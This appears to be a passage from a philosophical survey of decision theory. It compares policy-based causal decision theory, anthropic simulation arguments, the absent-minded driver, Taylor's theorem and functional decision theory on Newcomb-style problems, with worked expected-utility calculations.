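The reply does not distinguish between two meanings of "policy". A set of pairs is abstract and cannot influence a predictor, so the policy node has to stand for something physical, such as a program or a state of the agent's brain, that already existed when the predictor examined her. Choosing one box now does not cause that earlier state to have been different. So although every arrow in Barnett's graph is causal, the agent's supposed control over the top node is not causal in the ordinary sense. An orthodox causal decision theorist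 can accept the graph and the arithmetic but still reject the calculation as a guide to what the agent should do, because it evaluates something she can no longer affect.

The agent in the toxin puzzle has a stronger claim to this control, because she can still form or reject the intention before the scan. Someone who accepts Spohn's solution to that puzzle could therefore consistently take both boxes when she learns about them only after the prediction.

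### Preregistering for the gym

If an agent should follow the best policy, it might seem that she should also behave as though she had followed it so far. Barnett tests this with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year the gym promised a $100 discount to anyone who preregistered. The agent cannot remember whether she did, and her credence that she did is p. If she did, signing up now gains her $50. If she did not, it loses her $50. Therefore

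U(sign) = 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50.

Refusing is worth $0, so she should sign if p is above 0.5 and refuse if it is below. At p = 0.2, for instance, signing is worth −$30.

The best plan last year was to preregister and then sign, for a gain of $50. An agent who carried out the second half of this plan without considering whether she had carried out the first would sign even when p, her credence that she preregistered, was 0.2. Policy-based CDT does not recommend this, because it treats two policies as different only if they disagree about the act she is now considering. She compares being an agent who signs with being an agent who refuses, and p is the same in both cases. Policy-based CDT gives the same result as ordinary CDT, and she does not have to assume that she acted sensibly last year.

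A critic might divide the policies more finely by distinguishing preregistering and signing from signing without having preregistered. The first policy is worth $50. If the agent can choose it and is certain to have acted on it, she should sign whatever p is. Barnett replies that this changes the problem. If the policy she is choosing settles whether she preregistered, she cannot also be uncertain whether she did. Her uncertainty means last year's act was independent of the policy she now controls.

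A policy could influence an earlier act without settling it. Suppose that a single trait makes people keen to join gyms and more likely to preregister, and that this trait is part of the agent's policy. Her credence that she preregistered is 0.4, but it rises to 0.7 on the supposition that she has the signing policy. Signing is worth −$10 by ordinary CDT and $20 by policy-based CDT, so by the policy-based theory she should sign, even though she thinks she probably did not preregister. This calculation has the same form as the one that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Barnett avoids this result in the original gym example by specifying that p, the probability that she preregistered, is the same under both policies, which is a fair description of that example. In other examples, the agent will need to know which of her earlier acts her policy helped to cause.

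### Where the policy begins

Applying causal decision theory to a policy requires explaining why an agent may intervene on a policy she already had but not on the causes of that policy. In a deterministic world, the initial state of the universe settles her policy, but nobody thinks she should choose as if she controlled that state.

For Barnett, the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. The initial state of the universe does not qualify, because it leads to the procedure but does not implement it. For an artificial agent, the node is its original source code, even if this began as notes on a napkin, provided the notes led causally to the running program. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. The programmer who wrote the code is one of its causes and lies outside the agent's control.

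Changing the date of the policy can reverse the recommendation. In a case from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and B. Fallenstein, a researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. He can release a virus that will do $150 of damage to himself and $150 to the agent unless the agent pays him $100 to stop it. He will release it only if he becomes confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself so that it will never pay.

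Ordinary CDT treats the probability of the virus, q, as fixed. The agent expects to lose $150q if it modifies itself to refuse to pay, and $100q if it does not. So it leaves itself as it is, and the researcher foresees that it will pay and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein argue that applying CDT to the agent's policy would not help, because the researcher's copy of the code is already causally separate from the agent. Barnett replies that the relevant policy is the original code, which caused both the copy and the agent's later behaviour. Intervening on the original code changes what the researcher expects, so the agent should modify itself. If the policy were instead the code just after the researcher copied it, the intervention would come too late to affect him, and the agent should not modify itself.

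With human agents, it is harder to say what belongs to the policy and what merely influences it. This distinction matters in three stories Spohn tells about smoking. The figures from the earlier smoking case work for all three: smoking has a value of 1, cancer has a value of −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers. In the gene story, c stands for the agent's present credence that she will get cancer.

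| What causes the cancer | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Spohn's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | −7 | −2 | Abstain |
| A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | 1 − 10c | −10c | Smoke |
| The desire to smoke, by a route that does not involve smoking | −7 | −2 | Abstain |

The values in the last row assume that the agent can choose whether to have the desire. Ordinary CDT, applied to the act alone, recommends smoking, because the cigarette itself is harmless. Spohn thinks that a rational agent who knew these facts would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

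This is persuasive if "desire" means a decision to smoke, but much less so if it means a craving. Someone who turns down a cigarette can still crave one, in which case she keeps the risk of cancer and loses the pleasure of smoking. Spohn's decision node includes the agent's desires as well as the decision they lead to, and the agent may have little control over some of those desires.

Barnett finds a similar problem in a version of the gene story that replaces the gene with a lesion. If the lesion only influences the policy, an intervention on the policy does not change the lesion, and the agent should smoke. If the lesion is part of the policy, the intervention changes it too, and she should abstain. Barnett thinks that the lesion is intuitively only an influence, but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary". Defining the policy as something that implements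 a decision procedure suggests that a lesion that merely makes cigarettes attractive is not part of the policy, since it does not implement such a procedure. It is less clear how the definition applies to a lesion that changes how the agent weighs pleasure against risk.

The same question arises in Newcomb's problem, because the story does not always specify how the predictor works. In Barnett's version, the predictor may rely on a gene that predetermines the agent's choice, a study of her childhood, or her responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. If her responses to the test are effects of her policy, then so is the prediction, and policy-based CDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor relies on a gene that shaped her policy but is not part of it, the graph is the one Eells drew. Intervening on the policy then leaves the prediction unchanged, so policy-based CDT recommends taking both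 boxes.

An agent who does not know his method can combine the two possibilities. Let r be her credence that the prediction depended on her policy, with 99 per cent accuracy if it did. A one-boxing policy then raises the probability of the million by 0.98r and costs her $1,000, so one box is better if

0.98r × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that r must be greater than 1/980. With Newcomb's prizes, even a small chance that the predictor examined her policy is enough for policy-based CDT to recommend one box.

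## Agents who may be inside the predictor's simulation

Policy-based CDT supports one-boxing by letting the agent choose a policy that was already in place when the predictor examined her. Another causal argument for one-boxing keeps ordinary CDT unchanged and relies on the agent's uncertainty about where she is. A predictor could forecast her choice by running a detailed simulation of her, which faces two boxes, reasons as she does and chooses. If the simulation is good enough, she cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction.

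Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit the idea to several earlier writers, among them Scott Aaronson in 2005. Suppose the agent gives each position a credence of 1/2, and that in either position she cares about how much money the original takes home. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts a million dollars in the real opaque box. If she is the original, taking one box loses the usual $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

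0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Much less than an even chance would do. If c is her credence that she is the simulation, one box is better whenever

c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which means that c must be above 1/1001. The dominance argument fails here because it assumes that her act cannot affect the contents of the box, and she is no longer sure of that. One-boxing is also ratifiable, since its advantage is the same whatever she expects to do in the other position. In Spohn's graph a single decision causes both the act and the prediction. Here her act causes either the prediction or the real choice of boxes, and she does not know which.

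### How much credence each position gets

Equal credence is natural if the predictor always runs exactly one simulation. Cooper and colleagues also describe a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. He tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Before the toss, a plan to take one box has an expected value of $750,000, and a plan to take two has an expected value of $251,000.

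When the agent faces the boxes, she might keep her credence in heads at 1/2, because she would have faced them however the coin landed, and divide the rest equally between the two positions that exist after tails. This is called halfing, and it gives her credence 1/4 that she is the simulation. Alternatively, she might give each position credence 1/3, because over many repetitions there would be equally many originals after heads, originals after tails and simulations after tails. This is called thirding. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and erase her memory of the first waking.

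With Newcomb's usual prizes, both methods recommend one box. They disagree if the transparent box holds $400,000. The plan to take one box is still worth $750,000, and the plan to take two is now worth $650,000. At the moment of choice, the advantage of one-boxing is

halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,667.

A causal agent who reasons as a halfer takes both boxes and does worse than her best plan would have done, while a thirder follows the plan. The thirder calculates that her choice gains her $66,667. This is two-thirds of the plan's $100,000 advantage because there are 1.5 positions on average and she is evaluating a choice in only one of them.

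The general rule, which Cooper and colleagues call generalised thirding, weights each position by how often the agent should expect to be in it:

P(s) = E[number of times she is in s] / E[number of times she is in any position].

Its other name is the self-indication assumption (SIA).

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example of an agent who cannot tell her positions apart in 1997. A man driving home at night has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits. If he leaves at the first he gets 0, if he leaves at the second he gets 4, and if he passes both he gets 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He can't follow the plan "leave at the second exit", so the best he can do is choose a single probability p of driving on. His expected payoff is

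4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* calculates that the derivative of the expected payoff is 4 − 6p, where p is the probability of driving on, so the best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3. This plan has an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 1 for always driving on and 0 for always leaving.

Piccione and Rubinstein claimed that what the driver decides on the road can conflict with his plan. Suppose he is following the best plan and arrives at an exit. On each trip he expects to reach the first exit once and the second 2/3 of a time, so his credences are 3/5 and 2/5. Now he reconsiders, assuming that he will use whatever new probability x he picks at both exits. It is worth

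3/5 × (4x − 3x²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3x),

which is highest at x = 1/3. He would abandon his plan, although he always knew that he would reach an exit. The change would also be a mistake, since drivers who continue with probability 1/3 get only 1 on average.

In their 1997 reply, Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency. A driver at an exit controls only what he does there, and has to treat what he does at the other exit as given. If he is at the first exit and drives on, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3 and pass it with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. So his present options are worth

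leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

drive on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Leaving and driving on are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he had planned to drive on with a probability above 2/3, he would now prefer to leave, and if the probability were below 2/3, he would prefer to drive on. The best plan is therefore the only ratifiable one.

This diagnosis seems right to me. The faulty calculation counted the second exit twice, once in the driver's credences and again in the assumption that one choice settles both exits. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note, Aumann, Hart and Perry point out that probabilities can change without new information when someone is absent-minded. So the driver's credence of 2/5 in being at the second exit need not be suspicious, even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

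An evidential agent treats one choice as evidence about both exits, so she needs different credences from a causal agent. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe two pairings: CDT with generalised thirding, and EDT with "generalised double halving", which divides the probability of each whole history equally among the positions in it. When the evidential agent calculates her expected utility, she adds those shares back together, and in the driver's case she gets the value of the plan.

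### Taylor's theorem

The driver's result is an instance of a general theorem. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, compares CDT with updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the policy with the highest expected utility judged before the agent observes anything.

Taylor's environments have a starting state, rules for how each act leads from one state to another, and final states with a fixed utility. In each state the agent makes an observation, and several states can produce the same one. She has no memory, so a policy gives the probability of each act based only on the present observation. The expected number of steps must be finite. "Cartesian" means that a sharp line separates the agent from her environment. Newcomb's problem fits this framework only if the predictor's simulation counts as another state in which the agent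 herself acts.

Let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under a given policy, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of doing a in s and following the policy from then on. A policy is consistent with CDT and SIA if, for each observation, it uses only acts that maximise

Σ F(s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce the observation. The weights F(s) are the SIA credences before one divides them by their total. Taylor proves that every policy with the highest expected utility meets this condition.

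The proof considers a small change to the policy. Suppose that when the agent makes a certain observation, she does b slightly more often and a slightly less often, by an amount ε. To a first approximation, the value of the policy changes by

ε × Σ F(s) · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

The change might alter her act in two places on the same run, but the probability of that is of order ε², which is negligible for small ε. If the sum were positive, a small enough change would improve the policy, so the policy would not be the best. For the driver, driving on rather than leaving is worth 4 − 3p at the first exit and −3 at the second, and he reaches the first exit once and the second p times on average. The sum is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the derivative of the value of his plan with respect to p.

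Thirding works for a causal agent and halfing does not because a change in policy matters at each position in proportion to how often she is there. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the result for problems like the driver's, as a reader pointed out under Taylor's post. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham extend the approach to several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

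### Ratifiable policies that are not the best

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. Suppose that two copies of an agent choose between A and B without knowing which copy they are. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Let q be the probability of A under their common policy. For either copy, A has expected value 10q and B has expected value 5(1 − q), so three policies are ratifiable, namely q = 0, q = 1/3 and q = 1.

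| Probability of choosing A | Value of A | Value of B | Average payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

A copy who expects the other to choose B should choose B too, although both would be better off with A. The third policy has the lowest average payoff of any policy, 10q² + 5(1 − q)². Taylor compares the failure to a team game in which no player can improve the result by changing her choice alone, even though the team could do better.

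CDT with SIA therefore needs a further rule for choosing between ratifiable policies. Graded ratifiability would favour always choosing A over always choosing B, by 10 to 5. The agent could also compare the average payoffs of whole policies, but then she would be using UDT to make the choice.

A 2026 forum exchange concerned a harder case, in which the best policy isn't ratifiable. In the "best-of-3" problem from *Operationalizing FDT*, someone runs three identical simulations of a deterministic agent. Each copy can press a button, which costs $1, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. She ends up with $997 if all three press and nothing if none does. But not pressing is the only ratifiable choice. If she supposes that she presses, the other two also press and are enough to win the prize, so her own press only costs her a dollar. If she supposes that she doesn't press, the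 others don't either, so pressing alone would again only cost her a dollar.

One commenter replied that the best policy becomes ratifiable if the agent can randomise freely and precisely, as Taylor's theorem implies. Another tested this with a prize of $5. If each copy presses with probability P, the average result is

5(3P² − 2P³) − 3P,

which is highest at P ≈ 0.8873, where it is about $2.162. Always pressing gives $2. The commenter first calculated that a copy who expected the others to follow this policy would get $2.262 by not pressing, which would have meant that the policy was not ratifiable. A third participant found the slip. The correct figure is $2.162, the same as for pressing, so the policy is ratifiable after all.

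With the original $1,000 prize, the best P is about 0.9995. The chance that exactly one of the other two copies presses, so that the third copy's press decides whether they win, is then one in a thousand. Her press is therefore worth exactly the dollar it costs. Using this P gains less than a tenth of a cent over always pressing, but without this randomness CDT rejects the whole $997.

The post's author replied that the agent was deterministic by stipulation. That is fair, and it shows how much the theorem relies on random policies. The copies also have to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show that their results fail without this assumption, and a program whose simulations all use the same random seed violates it. Even when the copies can randomise, never pressing is still ratifiable, and more robustly so, because a copy who expects the others not to press strictly prefers not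 to press.

In the "impossible penalty" variant, pressing is free, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses. According to the post, a CDT agent will not press because she fears this penalty, even though three identical deterministic programs could never incur it. That claim is slightly too strong. If she supposes that she presses, the other two copies win the $1,000 whatever she does, so pressing ties with not pressing and is ratifiable. CDT therefore permits the profitable policy but gives her no reason to adopt it.

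### Predictors who do not simulate

The argument depends on the predictor running a copy of the agent. If the agent knows that the predictor instead used a gene or an inkblot test, as he might in Barnett's version of the problem, she knows she is the original and should take both boxes. If she is unsure how he makes his predictions, she should still take one box as long as her credence that she is a simulation is above 1/1001.

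Taylor also leaves open what happens when the agent can simulate the predictor. The predictor may then be too simple to run a copy of the agent, although he can still reason correctly about what she will do.

Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to predictors who run no simulation. They suggest that if something will act exactly as the agent does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. For less exact predictors, they start from a function that gives the probability of another party's act under each policy the agent might have, then look for simulations that would produce the same function.

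Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that stops her remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

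F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in the same way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. In this model there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has credence 6/7 that she is in a simulation. Her best policy, cooperating with probability about 0.88, is ratifiable. Always defecting is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy she could have.

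With a more general version of the method, Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is ratifiable whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The method does not work if that behaviour can jump abruptly. They prove that in this case no theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable in every problem, if the theory gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being in a position that never arises.

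The mathematics is sound, but it is doubtful that Dorothea should believe the model. Theodora runs no simulations. She would behave the same way if she ran four at each waking and ignored one of them, and Dorothea's credence that she is in a simulation would then be 8/9. As Cooper and colleagues note, infinitely many such models fit the same problem, and all of them make the same policies ratifiable. Because the credence can vary this much without affecting anything, it looks more like a way of recovering the value of the plan than a belief about where she is. The original argument is more persuasive because its agent has an ordinary reason to think that she may be in a simulation.

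### Whose money the simulation wants

So far we have assumed that the simulation cares about the original's payout. Suppose instead that it cares only about itself and gains nothing whichever boxes it takes. Then one-boxing makes no difference to the agent if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is the original, so with equal credences two-boxing is better by $500 in expectation. But if the simulation values each dollar the original receives as much as w dollars of its own, one-boxing is better when w is above 0.001.

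Selfish twins are a more serious problem. Suppose two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma with Lewis's payoffs, neither knows which twin she is, and each wants money only for herself. Defecting still earns each twin $1,000 more, whatever the other does, so how the agent divides her credence between the two positions makes no difference. Defecting is the only ratifiable policy, even if the twins can randomise. Taylor's theorem does not apply, because it assigns one utility to each final state, whereas a selfish agent values the same final state differently depending on which twin she is.

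If both twins wanted only the first twin's money, an agent who was unsure which twin she was would face Newcomb's problem again. Her cooperating would cost the first twin $1,000 if the agent was the first twin and gain the first twin $1,000,000 if the agent was the second, so at even odds it would be better by $499,500 in expectation. The self-interested Dorothea can have reason to cooperate in the same way, because a simulation of her inside Theodora's reasoning still wants a shorter sentence for the real Dorothea, whereas a selfish twin who might be Theodora would want a shorter sentence for Theodora.

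*Operationalizing FDT* lists defection against a twin among its objections to CDT. An agent's uncertainty about which twin she is does not answer this objection. A theory can recommend cooperation to purely selfish twins only if it lets each twin treat the other's choice as depending on her own, even though neither choice causes the other.

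## Functional decision theory and logical counterfactuals

Functional decision theory (FDT) allows each twin to do this. It treats an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. Both twins compute the same function. If it returned "cooperate", both would cooperate and each would get $1,000,000. If it returned "defect", each would get $1,000. So a twin who follows FDT cooperates, even if she is purely selfish and knows which twin she is.

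Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the fullest statement of functional decision theory in 2017. Soares and Levinstein (2017) argued for it more briefly in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented at a philosophy conference, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a revised version under the same title in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Their slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

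### Setting the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. The distant calculators are an example. Causal dependence, like the scribe's, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. The dependence can be imperfect, because a calculator can malfunction and a predictor's model of an agent can contain mistakes.

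CDT picks the act a that maximises E[U | do(A = a)]. FDT picks the a that maximises

E[U | do(F(P, G, x) = a)],

where F is the agent's decision function, P her credences, G her graph and x what she has observed. The arrows in G stand for logical dependence as well as causation. One of its variables is the output of the calculation that she is now performing. This sounds circular, but she needs only a name for the output and not its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

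For Newcomb's problem the graph is

function → act → payoff

function → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff.

Setting the output changes both the act and the prediction, so the values are the same as under EDT and policy-based CDT. One box is worth $990,000 and two boxes are worth $11,000, so she takes one box.

An agent who follows this reasoning becomes nearly certain that the opaque box is full. FDT blocks the change of mind that makes one-boxing unratifiable, in which she then decides to take the other box too. To consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her function returned "two boxes", and then the predictor's model would have returned it too and the opaque box would probably be empty. She therefore never compares $990,000 with $991,000. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she thinks it is a mistake to imagine her choice changing while an accurate forecast of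 it stays the same, but she does not believe any signal travels back in time.

When a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, FDT recommends that the agent smoke. The gene neither computes nor predicts the output of her decision function, so a different output would change whether she smokes but not her chance of cancer. FDT therefore gives a reason for treating this case differently from Newcomb's problem, as Nozick demanded. But Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should drop the smoking case, because it works only if the agent does not know her own desires.

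### Damascus and Olympus

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, survival is worth $1,000,000, and Death's predictions are perfect. Death would be in Aleppo if the agent's function returned "flee" and in Damascus if it returned "stay". She would die either way, but fleeing would also cost her $1,000, so FDT recommends staying.

An agent who follows CDT and deliberates to equilibrium stops when both cities look equally good. If d is her credence that she will stay, this happens when

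(1 − d) × $1,000,000 = d × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so d is 0.5005. If she then acts at random in line with her credences, she flees nearly half the time, and wastes $1,000 whenever she does. She would also refuse to pay a dollar for a coin that Death cannot predict, because in her calculation one of the two cities already offers at least an even chance of survival. FDT recommends buying the coin, since without it she is sure to die.

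Soares and Levinstein add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Survival is now worth $1,000. Going to Aleppo is free, but climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
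| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so CDT rejects it and it cannot pass any causal ratifiability test. FDT recommends it, because Death will be wherever she goes and $500 is better than nothing. Soares and Levinstein believe that cases like this have clearer answers than Newcomb's problem, but it is not obvious that this one does. As in Newcomb's problem, a dominated option pays better because someone has predicted the choice, and a committed two-boxer has the same reason not to climb as to take both boxes.

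### XOR Blackmail

FDT and EDT agree about all three of those cases. Both papers separate them with a problem that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and what she would do if he wrote to her asking for $1,000. He writes if and only if either she has termites or she would pay, but not both (logicians call this "XOR"). His letter explains this rule.

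| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If she receives the letter and pays, she has no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000. If she receives it and refuses, she certainly has them, so EDT values refusing at −$1,000,000. She therefore pays when the letter arrives.

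Under FDT, her function's output affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. If t is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, an agent who would pay expects to lose

$1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t),

and one who would refuse expects to lose $1,000,000 × t. With t at 0.01, these come to $10,990 and $10,000. FDT recommends refusing, and would do so for any t below 1. The payer gets more reassuring letters, but she has termites just as often.

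CDT also recommends refusing, because paying cannot remove termites. The two theories differ about what would have happened if she had paid. Under CDT, she would still have received the letter and had termites, so the predictor would have been wrong, whereas under FDT the predictor would not have sent the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ratifiability cannot rescue EDT here. This is true of Jeffrey's version if the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions, because refusing by accident would then still be a sign of termites. If he foresees only decisions, an agent who supposes that she has decided to pay expects no termites and would rather keep her $1,000, so paying fails Jeffrey's test. Paying fails the causal test in both cases.

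### Whether CDT imagines the impossible

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT preserves too many of the correlations between an act and the world, and CDT preserves too few. If someone takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000, CDT implies that she would have left with nothing had she taken one, which would mean that the perfect predictor had made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT reaches this result by changing what the agent's body does but not her decision function. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

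They also use this diagnosis against the dominance argument. Whether one option dominates another depends on what we hold fixed. Two-boxing dominates if we hold fixed the contents of the box, but one-boxing dominates if we hold fixed the match between a perfect prediction and the choice.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that CDT involves anything impossible. When a causal theorist asks what would happen if the agent took one box, she considers a scenario in which the agent's decision function returns "one box". Schwarz says that the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly do not require impossible scenarios.

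Schwarz seems to be right. The agent's brain might have been slightly different at the moment of choice, so that it computed another function, and a predictor who had examined her earlier would then have been mistaken. This is unlikely, and the story may rule it out by stipulating that the predictor is infallible, but it involves no contradiction. The calculator comparison fits only if she must still be computing the same function correctly. One may object that CDT evaluates options using scenarios the agent is almost sure will not occur, but causal theorists already accept this when they recommend taking two boxes.

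FDT has its own difficulty with causes that act on the decision. In Joyce's version of the case of the assassin whose brain lesion ruins his aim, 20 per cent of the population have the lesion, which also makes them more willing to shoot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. One would naturally draw an arrow from the lesion to the decision. But a lesion cannot change what a mathematical function returns, so Soares and Levinstein have to redescribe the case. In their version, the lesion affects which algorithm the assassin's brain runs, and with probability y that algorithm ignores FDT's advice. Shooting then adds

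(1 − y) × [0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10] = 2(1 − y),

so FDT recommends shooting. They grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers explain their own poor results in the same way. Whether either explanation is acceptable depends on which correlations really involve the agent's decision, so a defender of FDT cannot settle the matter by comparing average winnings alone.

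### Supposing that a function had another output

If FDT returns "one box" for a certain input, that output is mathematically necessary. To evaluate the alternative, the agent must suppose that FDT returns "two boxes" for the same input. This supposition is called a counterlogical because it contradicts a logical or mathematical truth.

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. The agent supposes that the function does not return "one box", although mathematics proves that it does. From "it returns one box" she can infer "it returns one box, or the opaque box contains a round square", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. But she has supposed that the first part is false, so the second must be true. She could use the same two steps to prove that the box is empty, and also that it holds a million dollars. She cannot assign an expected utility to two-boxing if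 those are its consequences.

Schwarz points out that mathematicians who suppose falsehoods reason like this. To prove there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one, accept whatever follows and stop when they reach a contradiction. An FDT agent has to stop before it reaches a contradiction, and it needs a rule that tells it when.

She also presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while she makes the supposition, although arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Her credences then break the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic rules about preference and belief. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that credences still obey the laws of probability under a supposition.

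It is also difficult to say what else changes when the agent supposes that FDT returns a different output. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first problem, does FDT still return B′ in the second? If not, FDT could recommend an act in the first problem because of the benefits of returning something other than B′ in the second, even if the two problems are unrelated.

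Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of counterlogicals, but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent's task is also easier than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because she only needs to know how predictions and copies of her would differ if her function returned something else, and people often handle such questions well.

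The mathematical example gives FDT less support than it needs. Mathematicians can treat both answers to the twin prime conjecture as open because nobody knows whether it is true, but an agent who already knows that FDT recommends one box must suppose something she knows to be false when she asks what would happen if it recommended two. The point about people is stronger, since most of us can say what an accurate predictor would have done if we had reasoned differently, and we agree in the standard cases. This shows that people have some workable method, but not that the method supposes a mathematical falsehood, since they may be imagining that they were slightly different people.

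### Attempts to define a logical intervention

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote FDT with an operator that would update an agent's credences as if a given logical sentence were true. They could not define it, so their official formula takes the graph of logical dependence as given. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has explained how to infer logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Yudkowsky replies in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* that many writers on CDT simply assume causal counterfactuals, so FDT is no less formal than their versions of CDT. That is a fair reply to those writers, but it does not answer the comparison with Pearl's work.

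One approach uses logical uncertainty. Until the agent finishes deliberating, she does not know what her function returns, so she could give each output some credence and condition on it. But this is an evidential version of FDT, in which any correlation with the output may affect her choice. It also fails when she gives an output zero credence, much as EDT cannot assign a value to an act she is certain not to perform.

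Timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, adds nodes for logical facts to an ordinary causal graph. Someone draws the graph by hand, then applies Pearl's rules to work out what would follow from each choice. Yudkowsky says this handles all the standard problems as well as CDT's formalism does, but it may not handle anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. Nobody has a general procedure for drawing the graphs, so whoever draws one for Newcomb's problem must decide whether the prediction belongs downstream of the agent's function, which is the hard part of the problem.

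An agent using a proof-based theory adds the supposed output to a formal system as a premise and searches for proofs about the payoff. Programmers can run this algorithm, for instance to have such agents play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Yudkowsky admits that the theory gives strange results in some cases. One possible reason is the principle of explosion, by which a contradiction implies every statement. If a program can prove that it will take two boxes, then it can prove that taking one would yield any payoff.

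Soares accepts that contradictions are part of choosing. In a remark that a reader quoted under Schwarz's review, he says that we write an algorithm that compares options and returns the best in order to make it contradictory for the algorithm to return a worse one. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) takes its title from the same idea. The idea explains why the options an agent rejects turn out to be impossible, but not what payoff she should assign them while she is still comparing.

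The most detailed recent attempt is *Operationalizing FDT*, the 2026 post that also contains the best-of-3 problem. It defines a logical intervention in three steps. The agent forgets any observations of variables downstream of her function's output, cuts the arrows into the output, and conditions on the output she is considering. FDT needs the first step because a prediction can be logically downstream of her choice even when she has already seen what the predictor did. CDT does not need it, because nothing downstream of a physical act has happened yet when she chooses.

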